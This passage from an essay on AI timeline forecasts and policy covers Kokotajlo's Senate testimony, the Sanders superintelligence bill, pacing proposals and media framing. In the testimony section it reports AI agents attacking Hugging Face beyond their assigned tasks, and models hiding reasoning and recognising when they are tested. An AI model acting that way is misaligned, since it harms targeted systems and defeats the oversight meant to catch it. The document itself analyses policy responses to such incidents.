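Sacks criticised forecasts in general but, in Lichtenberg's account, cited none with a probability or a deadline, so nobody can score the "narratives" he called wrong. Lichtenberg also does not connect the post to any government decision. But Sacks called the current situation "Goldilocks" and mostly wanted it to continue, though he hoped more American companies would work on open-source models. If his argument persuaded officials to leave AI companies alone, it would have had an effect without producing a policy change.

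### A forecast before the Senate

Daniel Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a US Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management. He told the senators that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research and could succeed "any year now". He guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

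In September, Kokotajlo gave the senators an event, a probability and a deadline, and said the guess was his own. His five-minute statement didn't mention that in 2025 he had moved his forecasts later, and in 2026 he had moved them earlier. The senators therefore heard only his current estimate, which was out of date within about six weeks. In November, he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Anyone who looks up the hearing next year will find only the September estimate, unless he sends the subcommittee a correction.

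Most of the testimony didn't depend on the date. Kokotajlo described a recent attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead. He argued that such behaviour will get harder to catch because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, reveal less in their written reasoning, and are becoming better than humans at hacking.

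He then asked for much more openness from AI companies. METR, the testing organisation, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on site. He also asked for a shift of computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and suggested 10% as an example.

A senator could support the first request whether automated research is two years away or 20, because the incidents had already happened. The second request depends more on Kokotajlo's forecast. It would cut the companies' research computing by about four fifths, which is much easier to defend if the chance of automated research by 2028 is 50% than if it is 5%.

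Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, testified at the same hearing. In his essay about the hearing, he used series of measurements to show how fast AI is changing. In one series, Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model. It made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Extrapolating from a series of test scores is less of a mistake than extrapolating from a series of forecasts, because a test score measures only what a system has already done. But a witness can choose two measurements as selectively as two forecasts, and a 17-fold gain on one coding task doesn't mean that research as a whole is going 17 times as fast.

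The testimony's effect is hard to isolate because it came at the end of a busy month. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) reported on 10 September that lawmakers were demanding action. The article called the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon, the latest catalyst, so the demands may not have been a response to the 2030 forecast. Senator Bernie Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

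A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill came out a week before Kokotajlo testified, so his testimony can't have prompted it. The Global News headline links the bill to concerns about rogue agents. A permanent ban doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, although an early date makes passing it more urgent.

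*Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their risks, and that America would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China. Such a system would respond to incidents, so a government could run it without agreeing on any timeline.

Between them, these officials had heard about rogue agents, a resignation, expert briefings and a 50% forecast. The bill came before the hearing, so the hearing can't have caused it, but the timing doesn't show which of the other factors mattered to Sanders or Bessent.

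### Calls to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP then made its own recommendations, including working with China on guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and preparing ways to verify that both countries keep to an agreement.

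IFP says that its international recommendations would create "option value", meaning that a government pays for the ability to act later without deciding now whether it will. Policies of this kind survive revisions better than immediate restrictions do. Suppose that automated AI research would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country by 2030. Preparation that costs 5 units and prevents the damage is worthwhile if the chance of automation by then is above 5%. A slowdown that costs 40 and does the same is worthwhile only above 40%. If forecasters lower the chance from 50% to 30%, the slowdown no longer pays for itself but the preparation still does. (Real measures would prevent only part of the damage, which raises both thresholds.)

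Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than the staff and called for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait would begin when such a model arrives, so changes in the forecasts would affect when companies expect to wait but not whether they have to.

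Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to pace development but had not yet meaningfully done so. He suggested checking whether companies really slow down by watching whether their progress towards automated research slows, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. So far, the staff letter has had a documented effect on IFP's recommendations, but there is no documented effect on what companies or governments do.

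The people who revise the best-known timelines also propose policies. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* on 5 August 2026 and its next timelines update on 16 August. The later update didn't prompt the proposal, though the team may already have known roughly what it would publish. A sceptical official could wonder whether the forecasts are shaped to support the proposals, but the team has revised its timelines in both directions, which offers some reassurance. When Kokotajlo's group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, he told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

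### "As soon as next year"

Publications that officials read soon covered the shorter timelines of November 2026. On 19 November, Croxton reported in Defense One, a military news site, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Nextgov/FCW, a sister site about government technology, also ran the story. The headline opened with a quote from an expert, "I was seriously wrong".

Readers who saw only the headline learned that at least one expert had changed his mind and that the earliest plausible date was close, but not how likely that date was or what the experts had thought before. The phrase "I was seriously wrong" also makes a revision sound like a confession. Some readers will respect an expert who admits a mistake, and others will wonder why they should believe him now.

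Von der Leyen and this headline both made forecasts about "next year". She expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, while the headline says that superintelligence *may* come in 2027. These are different claims, but people remember dates more easily than definitions, so if 2027 ends without superintelligence, someone can quote both as failed predictions. The headline would be harder to use this way if it included the probability. The coverage shows only that the forecast was available to officials, not that it affected policy.

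### The same frame, different policies

Politicians and their advisers have framed changing forecasts in four ways: as acceleration (AI is coming sooner than we thought), postponement (we have more time), failed prophecy (the forecasters were wrong, so we can ignore them) or persistent uncertainty (nobody knows, so we should plan for several outcomes).

| Frame | Example | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
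| Acceleration | Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Reaching superintelligence before China |
| Acceleration | Von der Leyen, May 2025 | A more flexible EU budget |
| Acceleration | Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Openness and less computing power for AI research |
| Postponement | Trent Kannegieter, 2024 | Steady safety research and no emergency measures |
| Failed prophecy | Sacks, August 2025 | Continued competition between AI companies |
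| Persistent uncertainty | European Commission, November 2025 | Plans for several scenarios |
| Persistent uncertainty | IFP, 2026 | Capacity to slow AI research if necessary |

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI researchers, expected powerful AI within a few years. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win the race to build it, while Kokotajlo wants America to slow down. They disagree about whether a rival country or the technology itself is the greater danger, and a forecast of when AI will arrive can't resolve that disagreement.

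In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027. He argued that leaders who believe an existential contest is three years away could justify almost anything, such as nationalising AI companies, excluding foreign researchers or banning large models. Ten more years, in his view, would make such steps unnecessary and leave time for safety research and for building trust between countries. His technical case has aged badly, since he wrote that language models can't reason. His policy argument doesn't rely on that case, but it also implies that some of these measures would be worth considering again if the forecast date moved earlier.

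When a forecast moves from 2028 to 2030, people could conclude that they have two more years to prepare, or they could decide that the forecasters have discredited themselves and may stop preparing. Sriram Krishnan's suggestion that *AI 2027* should change its name was closer to the second reaction, although only the forecast's dates had changed.

Uncertainty can also justify opposite policies. The Commission used it to ask for freedom to spend, and IFP used it to ask for new government capacity. A politician who dislikes regulation could use it to argue that the law can wait, because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous.

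### When institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much these dates matter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may eventually automate AI research, but they expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, both of which can start without agreement on a date.

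Slow adoption would make revisions to AI arrival dates less important. Suppose that an AI system able to do most office work arrives in 2030 and employers take another 15 years to reorganise around it, so the main effect on jobs comes in 2045. If forecasters then move the system's arrival to 2028, the effect moves to 2043, and a labour minister's plans barely change. She would learn more from a revised estimate of how long adoption will take, which few AI forecasters publish.

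The argument is weaker for the dangers that Kokotajlo described to the Senate. AI companies adopt their own systems first, and he says that AIs already write almost all of the companies' code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need hospitals or ministries to reorganise first. If an accident can begin inside an AI company, the delay between a new ability and its effects could be weeks, and a two-year revision to a forecast would matter a great deal.

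Von der Leyen had already made part of the institutional argument in Paris. A few minutes after saying that some people expected human-like reasoning within a year, she said that the main sectors of Europe's economy had only just begun to adopt AI and that Europe should focus on adoption.
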